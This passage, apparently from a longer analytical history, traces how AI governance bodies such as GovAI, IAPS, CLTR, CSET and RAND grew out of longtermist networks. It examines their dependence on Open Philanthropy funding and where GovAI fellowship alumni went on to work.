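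Charity accounts are good evidence for a date like this. Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* page shows that the charity filed the first set of accounts on 1 April 2025, less than five months after the separation, and the next set gives the same separation date. The accounts' background passages are less reliable. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) describes FHI as an affiliate that shared the charity's premises during that year, even though FHI had closed before the year began.

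### London, Washington and growth

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from around 30 at the start of the year, and six more were due to join in January 2026. These figures include people in visiting positions. The research team grew from 11 to 17, and annual spending almost doubled to $11.9 million.

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London, where it could more easily meet officials and hold events. It ran its first American fellowship in Washington that October. In its report, written at the start of 2026, GovAI said it was setting up a Washington office for later fellowships and for its long-term researchers there. It also planned to expand its research team by 25–50% that year and start work on new subjects, including military uses of AI and the automation of AI research.

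The fellowship grew from five people in 2019 to 74 in 2025, according to Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report, or 81, according to the report's chapter on training. Growth was rapid by either count, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the organisation's figures about itself as approximate.

GovAI's research in 2025 was often closer to the immediate needs of officials and companies than its early work. One report compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found little difference overall. In another, Luca Righetti estimated what AI might add to the risk of bioterrorism. He reasoned that if AI systems raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to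 1%. He equates this to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reached similar central estimates, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

Righetti's figures imply a loss of just over $8 million per death. Shulman and Thornley recommended this kind of cost-benefit reasoning.

Many of the people in charge of GovAI still come from FHI. Garfinkel has been with the group since Yale, and his chief of staff, Georg Arndt, was a project manager at FHI. The 2025 report lists five board members. Toby Ord was a longtime FHI researcher, Ding wrote FHI's report on Chinese AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before becoming the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The other two, McCauley and Toner, were already on the advisory board when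 GovAI relaunched.

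## The origins of IAPS, CLTR and similar organisations

GovAI came directly out of FHI, with the same people continuing the same work under a new legal form. IAPS's link to Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research charity, is almost as direct. CLTR's founders came from the British civil service, but much of their early funding and many of their co-authors came from longtermist circles. The connection to longtermism is looser still at two American institutions, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the think tank RAND, where a longtermist funder has supported work by national-security specialists.

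### IAPS and Rethink Priorities

Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 to do comparative research for donors choosing between causes. When it announced that Davis would become sole chief executive, Rethink Priorities said it had grown from two researchers to more than 60 staff, who worked on animal welfare, global health and AI policy. It is clearly part of effective altruism, but it is not a longtermist organisation in the way that FHI was, because it also studies subjects such as shrimp welfare and immunisation reminders. Its AI Governance and Strategy team worked on questions much closer to FHI's. In 2022 Ashwin Acharya, a researcher on the team, helped to organise a conference for people working on strategy and policy for existential risk from AI.

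By June 2023 the team had 11 staff and had just narrowed its work to four subjects:

- Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald worked on compute, the hardware that AI runs on. Grunewald studied how far American export controls kept advanced chips from Chinese buyers, including the chance of large-scale smuggling. Aarne looked at whether mechanisms built into the chips could restrict dangerous uses.
- Oliver Guest worked on China, and in particular on how unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts might deal with AI risk.
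- Zoe Williams, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien worked on the companies that build frontier AI. They described each safety measure in tiers, so that a company could adopt a cheap version at once and a more demanding one if the risk passed some threshold.
- Acharya, Bill Anderson-Samways and Patrick Levermore worked on American regulation. For the next three months they planned mainly to advise contacts in think tanks, technical organisations and government who had the connections and mainstream credibility to influence policy directly.

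In its last plan, the team more or less conceded that it did not yet have that credibility. Governments and the public had become interested in AI faster than the team expected, so it decided to give relatively more attention to governments and less to companies, and to build connections outside its existing network. It also decided to write shorter papers more quickly, because officials were suddenly asking for advice and the results of a two-year research project would have reached them too late.

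Rethink Priorities turned the team into an institute later that year and announced the launch in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. IAPS's own launch text, also titled *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, describes work planned for 2024. It sets out the same two methods as the old team, almost word for word: research that leads to concrete recommendations, and better coordination and recruitment across the field. It lists three teams, on regulation, compute, and international governance and China, but then refers to "the above four areas", probably because an earlier draft still had a separate team for work on AI companies.

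The research also continued. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) reported that its researchers had catalogued evidence of substantial chip smuggling into China, the problem Grunewald was studying in 2023. It also said that two bills in Congress drew on its work: the Chip Security Act on its research into verifying where chips are, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on its proposal to reward or protect whistleblowers who report breaches of export controls. IAPS is the only source for these claims, and a bill can draw on several groups at once. But the subject clearly carried over from a small team inside a charity to draft legislation. There is continuity of people too, as Williams is now IAPS's managing director.

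Rethink Priorities set up IAPS under its own legal status, much as Effective Ventures housed GovAI. On its website, IAPS names Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor and describes itself as accountable to that charity's board. This text was still online in April 2026, but it is undated and may be out of date. *Benefits and Perks* (2025), a Rethink Priorities sheet for IAPS staff dated December 2025, is firmer evidence of the arrangement at that time. It describes Rethink Priorities as the body that "legally supports" IAPS and provides its health insurance and parental leave.

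By then the two organisations had agreed to part. In late 2025 Rethink Priorities was preparing for IAPS to become independent, on the grounds that both would achieve more separately and that IAPS needed different operational support. The sponsorship therefore lasted at least until the end of 2025. The web page suggests that it was still in place in April 2026, if the page was up to date.

Rethink Priorities was the fiscal sponsor of IAPS and also supplied its staff, its research programme and a co-founder, Wildeford. Sponsorship alone would be weak evidence that IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities, because the charity has supported varied projects. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, which reproduces text from the charity's tax filing, lists those it sponsored or incubated in 2023, including Epoch, which studies trends in AI, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and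 the Insect Institute. Open Philanthropy (2024) also funded IAPS under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

### CLTR and the parliamentary group

CLTR was originally called Alpenglow, according to the edit history of its EA Forum entry. Its legal name still includes "Alpenglow", as shown in the Future of Life Institute's grant notice *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*.

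CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, had both worked in government. Mercer trained as a lawyer and held a senior post at a London public affairs consultancy. He then became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also wrote speeches and advised on policy in the Secretary of State's office, according to a biography published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Dannreuther worked across seven departments, including the Cabinet Office, according to CSER. While in government she co-founded HIPE, a network that helps civil servants to maximise the impact of their careers. 80,000 Hours does much the same for effective altruists, though CSER's description of HIPE does not mention effective altruism.

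According to CSER, neither of CLTR's founders had worked in AI research or academic philosophy. CLTR was meant to connect policymakers with academics who had those skills. Its early supporters were more typical of longtermism than its founders were. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and a private foundation concerned mainly with impact investing and poorer countries.

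Alpenglow, like FHI and CSER, also received policy support from the staff of an all-party parliamentary group on future generations. Such groups are informal bodies in which MPs and peers from different parties pursue a shared interest. Sam Hilton, one of the group's coordinators, describes its work in a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a book of essays from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who want to protect future generations. From March 2019 to April 2020 the group cost £38,000, most of which paid for the equivalent of one full-time employee, and its membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75.

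The group began badly, because Brexit left MPs little time for anything else and few people came to the group's events. After the general election of December 2019, more than fifty parliamentarians came to its annual meeting. After COVID-19 arrived, the staff turned to risk and asked for a House of Lords select committee on how government assesses and manages it. The Lords agreed, and Hilton counts this as the group's one significant success.

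It is hard to know how much credit the group deserves. A committee on risk must have been unusually easy to get in the middle of a pandemic. Hilton also reports that the phrase "future generations" had become about 2.5 times as common in parliamentary debates since the group's creation, but climate campaigners were using the phrase too. He calls such changes only signs that the group's work was contributing.

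John Bird, a co-chair of the group and its best-known ally, had come to it by a different route. He had been homeless early in life and later founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell. He wanted a political system that would prevent poverty instead of dealing with its consequences. His Future Generations Bill, modelled on existing Welsh legislation, would have made ministers and civil servants take the long term into account and created a commissioner to oversee them. Hilton and his colleagues helped to draft it.

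#### *Future Proof*

In June 2021, these British organisations jointly published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a report addressed to the British government on extreme risks, chiefly pandemics and AI. Its eleven authors came from CLTR, CSER and FHI, and also included Hilton. FHI's list of publications names four of them, Ord, Nelson, Lewis and Anderljung. Jade Leung, another member of the original governance team in Oxford, was also an author.

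The report made recommendations on biosecurity, AI, government risk management and funding for research into extreme risks. The part on risk management is the least obviously longtermist. In its press release, the Future of Humanity Institute noted that Britain's pandemic plans before COVID-19 had assumed an influenza outbreak, so a coronavirus caught the government off guard. If each department prepares only for the threats it already knows, someone else has to look for the others.

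Ord set out a structure for managing risk in written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into risk. Ord's *Three lines of defence* borrowed the structure from industry. In the usual corporate version, the managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks, a separate risk office supervises them, and internal auditors check both. The head of the risk office is often called a chief risk officer. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended *Future Proof* as "required reading" for the world's leaders.

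Much of this is ordinary risk management, but longtermism influenced the choice of risks, since Ord and his colleagues cared most about the ones that could do permanent damage.

The report's proposals are much easier to establish than its effect on what the government adopted. When it came out, Mercer noted that ministers had already promised an AI strategy, a National Resilience Strategy and a biosecurity review, and he urged them to make extreme risks central to all three. The publication of those documents would therefore not show that the report had influenced the government, and neither would its press coverage or its list of eminent authors. Better evidence would be a specific measure that ministers had not been planning, together with an official's account of where the idea came from.

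The three institutions continued to work together. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022), each signing for his own institution, made further proposals in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*. They suggested that chief risk officers from different countries meet annually to compare risk assessments and ask why some countries had been better prepared for COVID-19. They also wanted Britain to begin light international arrangements with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which might eventually lead to a treaty. By this time CLTR was working as its founders had intended, with academics from Oxford and Cambridge providing the expertise and former officials presenting it to Whitehall. It developed within the longtermist network, but unlike IAPS it was never a department of an older body.

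### CSER and the Institute for Law and AI

CSER was founded at Cambridge in 2012, seven years after FHI, and its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. Existential risk was a central idea at both centres. But CSER also had independent origins. One of its founders, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, worries about the future for somewhat different reasons than Bostrom does.

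Rees also wrote a chapter of *The Long View* that Cargill and John introduce as a distinct justification for longtermism. He argues that this is the first century in which one species has the power to decide the future of the whole biosphere, and he puts AI alongside population growth, biodiversity and climate change. Most of these are familiar concerns in conservation biology, and his argument doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. CSER is better described as FHI's close collaborator than as its offshoot.

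The Institute for Law and AI was originally called the Legal Priorities Project. The old name suggests a link to effective altruism, where "priorities research" means working out which problems deserve attention first, and it resembles the name of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, though a name is weak evidence. Christoph Winter, the institute's founder and director and an assistant professor of law at Cambridge, writes in his introductory letter to its *Annual Report 2025* that it began with discussions in 2019.

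The institute ended 2025 with 28 core staff, up from 20. That year, its researchers argued that a proposed US federal moratorium on state AI laws raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate can include in a budget bill. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Another team developed the idea of "law-following AI", which developers would design to refuse illegal actions.

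Some of this work also connected the institute to the other organisations in this history. The institute lists a report on how the American government could bring in technical experts during an AI-related security crisis. Williams and O'Brien, who had worked on AI companies at Rethink Priorities in 2023, helped write it.

### CSET and RAND

CSET opened at Georgetown in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its founding funder. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and had earlier worked on existential risk at FHI. Helen Toner, now on GovAI's board, was also at CSET from the start. Matheny became president of RAND in 2022, and Open Philanthropy has also supported RAND's AI work.

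Matheny's career shows why it is hard to classify every organisation as either longtermist or not. He had worked on existential risk before he led an intelligence research agency, and both experiences qualified him to run CSET, a centre on security and technology. Counting CSET as longtermist because of his work on existential risk would be as arbitrary as counting it as an arm of the intelligence services because of his time at the agency.

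RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s, so longtermists can have influenced only its later development. In RAND's podcast interview *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* (2026), Michael Mazarr, who had long worked on national security, recalled that RAND had brought several people like him into its AI work about two and a half years earlier. Their job was to add a broader view of security and international relations to a field with many technical questions.

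Mazarr calls AI "potentially the most wide-ranging and influential general purpose technology in human history". He argues that a country's success may depend on how well its society absorbs the shocks from AI, not just on whether it has the best models or the largest data centres. This is close to the general-purpose-technology perspective that Dafoe had urged on longtermists in 2020. But a scholar of international relations could easily reach the same view from the history of the Industrial Revolution, Mazarr's own comparison, so the similarity is not evidence that either man got the idea from the other.

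A sceptic might reply that individual analysts' beliefs don't matter, because funders can decide which questions have staff to answer them. This is partly right. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* advertises research on American strategy for artificial superintelligence, alongside studies of a possible war with China and of how quickly the two countries adopt new technology. In 2014, only Bostrom and a few others worked on superintelligence. A funder who wanted security experts to take the subject seriously would welcome its place in RAND's research.

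Yet RAND's own stated reason for the work is that frontier AI is advancing and a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible. A defence think tank would have had to notice that eventually, whoever funded it. The funding may well have made the work start earlier or grow larger. Measuring that effect would require comparing what RAND published on AI with what similar think tanks without such funding published at the same time.

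The phrase "grew from longtermist networks" therefore means something different for each kind of organisation. For IAPS, it means that the organisation would not exist without its effective altruist parent. For CLTR, it means that the two former officials who founded it would have had far fewer collaborators and probably much less money without those networks. For CSET, it is true of the decision to start the centre, but it has little bearing on an analyst who joined later to study Chinese military procurement. For RAND, it can be true only of particular programmes.

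The difference between the first and last of these cases has also narrowed since 2023, because IAPS now recruits from national security. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* announced an executive director who had served on the National Security Council and at the State Department. Wildeford stayed on as chief strategy officer. Rethink Priorities has begun to build another AI strategy team, because it sees plenty to do on AI beyond the Washington policy work that now takes up most of IAPS's time.

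## Grant records and what they show about dependence

FHI, GovAI, IAPS, CLTR, CSET and RAND have all taken money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy published the amounts of its grants, and Good Ventures keeps parallel records, such as *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

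The largest grant launched CSET in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* puts it at $55 million over five years. The EA Forum's entry on CLTR gives the sums up to June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which distributes effective altruists' donations.

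| Recipient | Funder | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | Launch, 2019 | $55,000,000 |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | January and August 2021 | $46,920,000 |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | General support, 2017 | $1,995,425 (£1.6m) |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Global catastrophic risks, 2018 | $12,250,810 |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Six others | $6,193,000 |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | Ten, 2020 to February 2025 | $12,994,152 |
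| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | May and June 2025 | $3,800,000 |
| IAPS | Open Philanthropy | January 2024 | $2,916,898 |
| IAPS | Open Philanthropy | April 2024 | $828,049 |
| CLTR | Open Philanthropy | Three years' general support | £4,000,000, plus matching of up to £3,000,000 |
| CLTR | Survival and Flourishing Fund | To June 2022 | Over $2,800,000 |
| CLTR | EA Infrastructure Fund | To June 2022 | $100,000 |
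| RAND | Open Philanthropy | Gift, 2025 | $2,500,000 |

Sandberg and the university both put the 2018 grant to FHI at £13.3 million, but this was closer to an upper limit than to the amount paid. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the foundation offered up to £13,428,434 over three years, with part of it conditional on successful hiring. It had committed $12.25 million by its last update in January 2021. By then the Faculty had frozen hiring, and Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent.

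Much of that money was for other work, including biosecurity and a training programme for young researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020, estimates that less than 35% of the 2018 package supported AI governance, or at most $4.3 million. The foundation called such estimates "just guesses".

GovAI's total, on the other hand, is too low, because Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GovAI begins after the grants it made for Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017 and at FHI in 2018. The payee can also be different from the organization a grant supports. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* records a two-year grant of $2.5 million that went to GovAI through the Centre for Effective Altruism, GovAI's fiscal sponsor.

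### Shares of income

According to Sandberg, FHI got 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy became its most important funder only after 2016.

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy from the start. After its third round of funding, in 2021, CSET put its total funding at over $100 million. Open Philanthropy's three grants come to $101.9 million, so the foundation had supplied practically all of CSET's money up to then. CSET has since found other donors. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3 million in 2022 for research on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*) and another $275,000 in 2024. The two grants equal about 3% of what Open Philanthropy had given.

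CLTR's early funding was more mixed. Besides the two funders in the table, it received over £1 million from a private foundation and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, whose interests include AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund supplied roughly two-thirds of this known income. Open Philanthropy later offered to match donations, which gave CLTR a reason to seek other donors. If CLTR raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would contribute £7 million of the resulting £10 million.

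For GovAI, we can only compare grants with spending. Open Philanthropy's four awards in 2025 total $7.2 million, which is 61% of the $11.9 million GovAI spent that year and about as much as it spent on staff. The 61% isn't a share of income, because an award may pay for work in a later year.

The share of GovAI's spending covered by grants can change a good deal depending on the year in which the grants are counted. GovAI spent about $6 million in 2024, and the three awards dated that year come to $3.5 million, or 58%. But Open Philanthropy listed GovAI's 2023 grant as $1.5 million in March 2024, and Good Ventures' copy of the listing shows that it had doubled to $3 million by July. If we count the increase as 2024 money, the share rises to 83%. GovAI's first audited accounts, which cover 2024, would be a better source for the true share.

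GovAI also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many small donors for supporting it in 2025, but does not say how much each gave. It names no company or government department among its funders. The two 2024 grants to IAPS total $3.7 million, but their share of its income cannot be calculated without a figure for the total.

### The collapse of FTX and a new name

In November 2022 the field lost a donor that had seemed comparable to Open Philanthropy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which ended the Future Fund, a funder of longtermist causes financed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Organisations that already had their money risked having to return it, since a bankruptcy estate can try to recover gifts made before the collapse.

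IAPS did not yet exist, and FHI could not freely hire with the money it already had. GovAI was more exposed because it was legally part of Effective Ventures, which had received FTX money and later agreed to return it. A legal claim on Effective Ventures could have affected GovAI even if GovAI had never applied to the Future Fund. The loss of expected grants is harder to establish for each group, because a charity's accounts show little about grants that were promised but never paid.

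Open Philanthropy's awards to GovAI grew afterwards, from $2.5 million for two years in December 2021 to at least $3.5 million in 2024 alone. GovAI was expanding anyway, so this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was replacing FTX. The two funders were also not entirely separate. Nick Beckstead handled FHI's 2018 grant at Open Philanthropy and later ran the Future Fund, so a group that failed to persuade him at Open Philanthropy would have had to persuade him again at the Future Fund.

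Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It described its mission as unchanged and said it would do more to help other funders (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it had directed more than $4 billion of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving and would now offer free advice to anyone wanting to donate large sums. This formalised and expanded work it had begun over the previous two years.

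The new name does not itself change how dependent any grantee is, but dependence will be harder to measure from accounts if other donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice. A think tank might list three foundations as donors when the same few advisers recommended all three grants.

### Selection or influence

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* reviews the history of philanthropy to reduce extreme AI risk, using published research, journalism and the movement's own writing. They did no interviews and collected no new grant data. They found that Open Philanthropy had quickly become the main funder, with $330 million in grants for the field by 2023, and that this let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

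Campos and Schiff also argue that reliance on a few rich donors exposes the movement to whatever happens to those donors, citing the Bankman-Fried scandal. They worry too that close friendships between funders, researchers and AI companies may discourage grants for work hostile to the companies. These risks are plausible, but the chapter gives no example of a grantee that changed its opinion to get or keep a grant, and Campos and Schiff themselves call for interviews and historical research. The chapter also puts FHI's founding in 2003, two years too early.

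A grantee may agree with its funder because the funder chose people who already agreed with it (selection) or because the grantee adapted to please the funder (influence). Journalists have mostly been interested in influence, but selection is much easier to document.

FHI is the best example of selection. Bostrom had published on existential risk for well over a decade before Open Philanthropy's large grants, and he wrote *Superintelligence* when most of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School and an insurer. In the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, Beckstead praised FHI's existing work on AI and humanity's long-term future and hoped the money would expand it. He knew that work well, having written an FHI report with Bostrom, Ord and others in 2014. Two years after the large grant, Open Philanthropy gave FHI another $1.6 million through the Committee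 for Effective Altruism Support.

Open Philanthropy also said openly that it chose CSET for its leadership. It wrote that Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible cost-effectively, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. Matheny left for the White House early in 2021, but Open Philanthropy still gave CSET $38.9 million that August. Its support evidently did not depend on him alone, though Open Philanthropy may have been satisfied that his successors would continue his plans.

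Yet Open Philanthropy did not generally require grantees to share its outlook. It described its AI programme as part of its "longtermism-motivated portfolio", but said it would support useful work whether or not the grantee was interested in AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It thought relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus. Its 37 grants up to 2020 included funding for the World Economic Forum, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CSET received five times as much as FHI, but this does not mean it was more longtermist.

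A grantee in 2020 would also have struggled to work out which opinions on regulation would please the foundation. Open Philanthropy said it did not know whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it, for example by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. It had no concrete list of the intermediate goals it favoured. It said its priorities overlapped with those in Dafoe's 2020 essay but were not identical.

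The clearest case of money changing FHI's research involves other funders. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the staff produced what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about. He quotes a comment from the time that chasing academic grants "forces us to do some work that is less relevant". He writes that FHI's later work with Amlin on risks in the insurance industry was useful but not a natural fit.

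Sandberg contrasts this with Open Philanthropy's money, which left FHI free to expand its research as it thought best. Someone who already agreed with his funder would probably report the same thing, so this is weak evidence that the money had no influence. The earlier episode is more informative, because the researchers changed what they worked on to suit their funders but kept their opinions about what mattered. A list of their publications would have misrepresented those opinions.

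Funding can also change a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 20 of a field's 100 researchers think extinction is the most important risk from AI, and a foundation pays for 30 more who agree with them. The share with this view rises from 20% to 38%. A newcomer will then meet more people who hold it, and an official looking for an expert is more likely to find one of them. This kind of influence may matter more than pressure on individual grantees, and a funder can have it just by supporting the people it honestly thinks are best.

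The terms of a grant affect how much pressure it puts on the recipient. About three-quarters of the $13 million that Open Philanthropy lists for GovAI was general support, which GovAI could spend on the research it thought best. But GovAI received three awards in 2024 and four in 2025, whereas CSET began with five years of funding. An organisation that expects to ask for more money within months has more reason to worry about disappointing its funder.

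The organisations' own funding policies mostly guard against corporate influence rather than dependence on a single funder. IAPS, like GovAI, accepts no money from for-profit organisations. It also refuses any money that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence, and relies entirely on nonprofit foundations and individual donors. These rules stop an AI company from paying directly for favourable research, but they also reduce the number of possible donors, which can leave a group more dependent on the remaining foundations. IAPS's policy sets no limit on how much can come from one foundation. Nonprofit donors may also have ties to industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Campos and Schiff report that defenders of the grant thought it might have increased the foundation's influence over the company's approach to safety.

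Better records could show whether funders chose people who already agreed with them or influenced what grantees thought. A researcher would need to compare what grantees wrote before and after their first grant with what narrowly rejected applicants wrote over the same period. If both groups began with similar views and only the grantees moved closer to the funder's, that would be good evidence of influence. Grant agreements and comments on drafts could show whether the funder had asked for changes. The FTX collapse offers another test, since some groups lost promised money for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If those groups then moved towards the remaining funders' interests, and similar groups that had lost nothing did not, the most likely explanation would be that they needed the money.

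Even then, some cases would be hard to settle. Open Philanthropy was already funding Dafoe's work in 2017, the year he drafted his research agenda, so GovAI has hardly any period before the funding to compare with the period after it.

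## Careers from research groups into government, companies and think tanks

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe argued that most of the value of AI governance research came from the people it trained and connected, and much less from its papers. Those people's later careers are therefore a reasonable measure of what the field's builders achieved, and the most visible sign of researchers moving into mainstream policy. A short fellowship is a common way into the field, and GovAI's is the best documented.

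### How GovAI's fellowship works

GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* describes the selection process for a cohort due in London from January to April that year. Candidates send a written application, and the promising ones take an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. Those who do well complete a paid work test from home and then a remote interview. GovAI looks for clear writing, useful expertise, good judgment about which research is worth doing, and a "serious interest" in a career in AI governance. It has no strict degree requirements. It also does not ask for any connection to effective altruism, so a candidate could pass every stage without having heard of longtermism.

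Each fellow gets £11,000 and a supervisor. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose a research project, which might become a journal article, a report or an op-ed. For the rest of the three months they meet their supervisors weekly, comment on one another's drafts, and attend seminars and Q&A sessions with people who work in AI governance. Staff also discuss possible next jobs with fellows, but the fellowship does not guarantee one.

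GovAI has since added an "applied track" for people who want to do work other than research, such as communications or running programmes. Outside organisations propose many of the projects, and GovAI says these have included the UK government's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. A fellow might therefore spend three months on a task for that funder or for a possible future employer.

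Competition for places has become intense. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from the next annual report.

| Year | Applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 250 | 5 |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 |

GovAI almost certainly took on 81 fellows in 2025, though Garfinkel's introduction to the same report has 74. GovAI describes the 2025 intake as a 125% increase on the previous year's 36 fellows, which makes exactly 81. It also describes its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as a rise of nearly 25%, which fits 81 much better than 74. GovAI doesn't explain the lower number.

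GovAI accepted around one in 200 applicants in 2025, compared with about one in 28 two years earlier. The 2025 rate is approximate because some applicants wanted places in 2026. GovAI also noticed more mid- and late-career applicants who wanted to move from neighbouring fields. Such people are less likely to have formed their views inside effective altruism, although GovAI does not report how many applicants came through the movement.

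### A year after the fellowship

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, which GovAI defines to include "AI safety more broadly". The 60% would therefore exclude a fellow who joined a technical safety team but include one who took a job on AI policy at a trade ministry, so it doesn't measure how many alumni stayed in the AI safety community.

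It also does not show how much difference the fellowship made. In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent thought that the programme had advanced their career by a year and would increase their future impact by 50%. But people chosen from thousands of applicants would often have found good jobs anyway, and they cannot know what careers they would have had without the fellowship. A comparison with candidates who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place would be much more convincing.

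In its annual reports, GovAI names the destinations it chose to mention as successes. Those from the 2025 fellowships include the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Institute for Law and AI. Such a list would be unlikely to include fellows who became schoolteachers or went back to corporate law. GovAI has some idea of how many such fellows there are, because it has built a database of its alumni's careers, but its report gives only the overall percentage and no breakdown of those who left.

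*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an outside count posted on the forum LessWrong, produced a higher figure. It used the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 118 from GovAI, and found that around 80% of alumni appeared to be working in AI safety. The post describes this as a quick estimate that relied partly on AI tools and partly on a subjective judgment of what counted as AI safety. It also treats GovAI as an AI safety fellowship, so its categories differ from GovAI's own.

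The larger problem is that, by the author's estimate, the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because many never mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. A commenter suggested that those who had left the field would be especially likely to omit the fellowship. If the profiles cover only a third, the true share still working in AI safety could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the missing alumni stayed, to 93%, if all of them did.

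The same data are better evidence of how people move among the research groups. One in five of the GovAI fellows had done at least one other fellowship. There were nine direct moves between the GovAI and IAPS programmes, and 13 between GovAI and ERA, another research fellowship. These are minimum figures, because a missing profile can hide a move.

Some people who leave research groups also move to organisations that keep ties to those groups. GovAI alumni founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises international dialogues on AI safety. It has since taken on at least one GovAI fellow from 2025 and proposed projects for the applied track. GovAI now offers would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from partner funders, so more of its alumni may work for one another.

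### Dafoe, Leung and Anderljung

Three members of the early Oxford group took different routes into positions of influence.

Allan Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021 but kept a formal role at GovAI until 2024, when GovAI replaced its advisory board with a board of directors. His Oxford Martin School biography still lists him on the board, but it is out of date, and GovAI's website now describes him as its founding director. The conflict of interest that a forum commenter had objected to in 2021 therefore lasted until 2024. That year GovAI was also giving some AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, though it does not say which ones.

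The year before Dafoe moved to DeepMind, he argued that the field should prepare experts who could advise powerful institutions when decisions came up. A leading AI laboratory is one of those institutions, so he may have been carrying out his own plan rather than turning away from longtermism. He may also have wanted a more interesting job.

Jade Leung went into government, and by November 2025 she was both chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Britain had announced the institute at the 2023 Bletchley summit as the AI Safety Institute. Four years before she held both posts, Leung co-wrote *Future Proof* with ten others, which urged ministers to take extreme risks from AI seriously.

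She was also still in contact with her old colleagues. That month she spoke at GovAI's London office, at an event on the two years since the Bletchley summit, and GovAI listed both her titles. The other speakers included the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Stanford. The institute and GovAI had already published joint work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had held a conference together on company safety frameworks. All this is good evidence of a continuing professional tie but much weaker evidence of what Leung believes, since an official responsible for AI safety would have reason to talk to GovAI whatever she thought about future generations. Advisers to a Prime Minister also have less freedom than academics to publish their opinions, so if she never mentions longtermism in public, we should not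 conclude that she has given it up.

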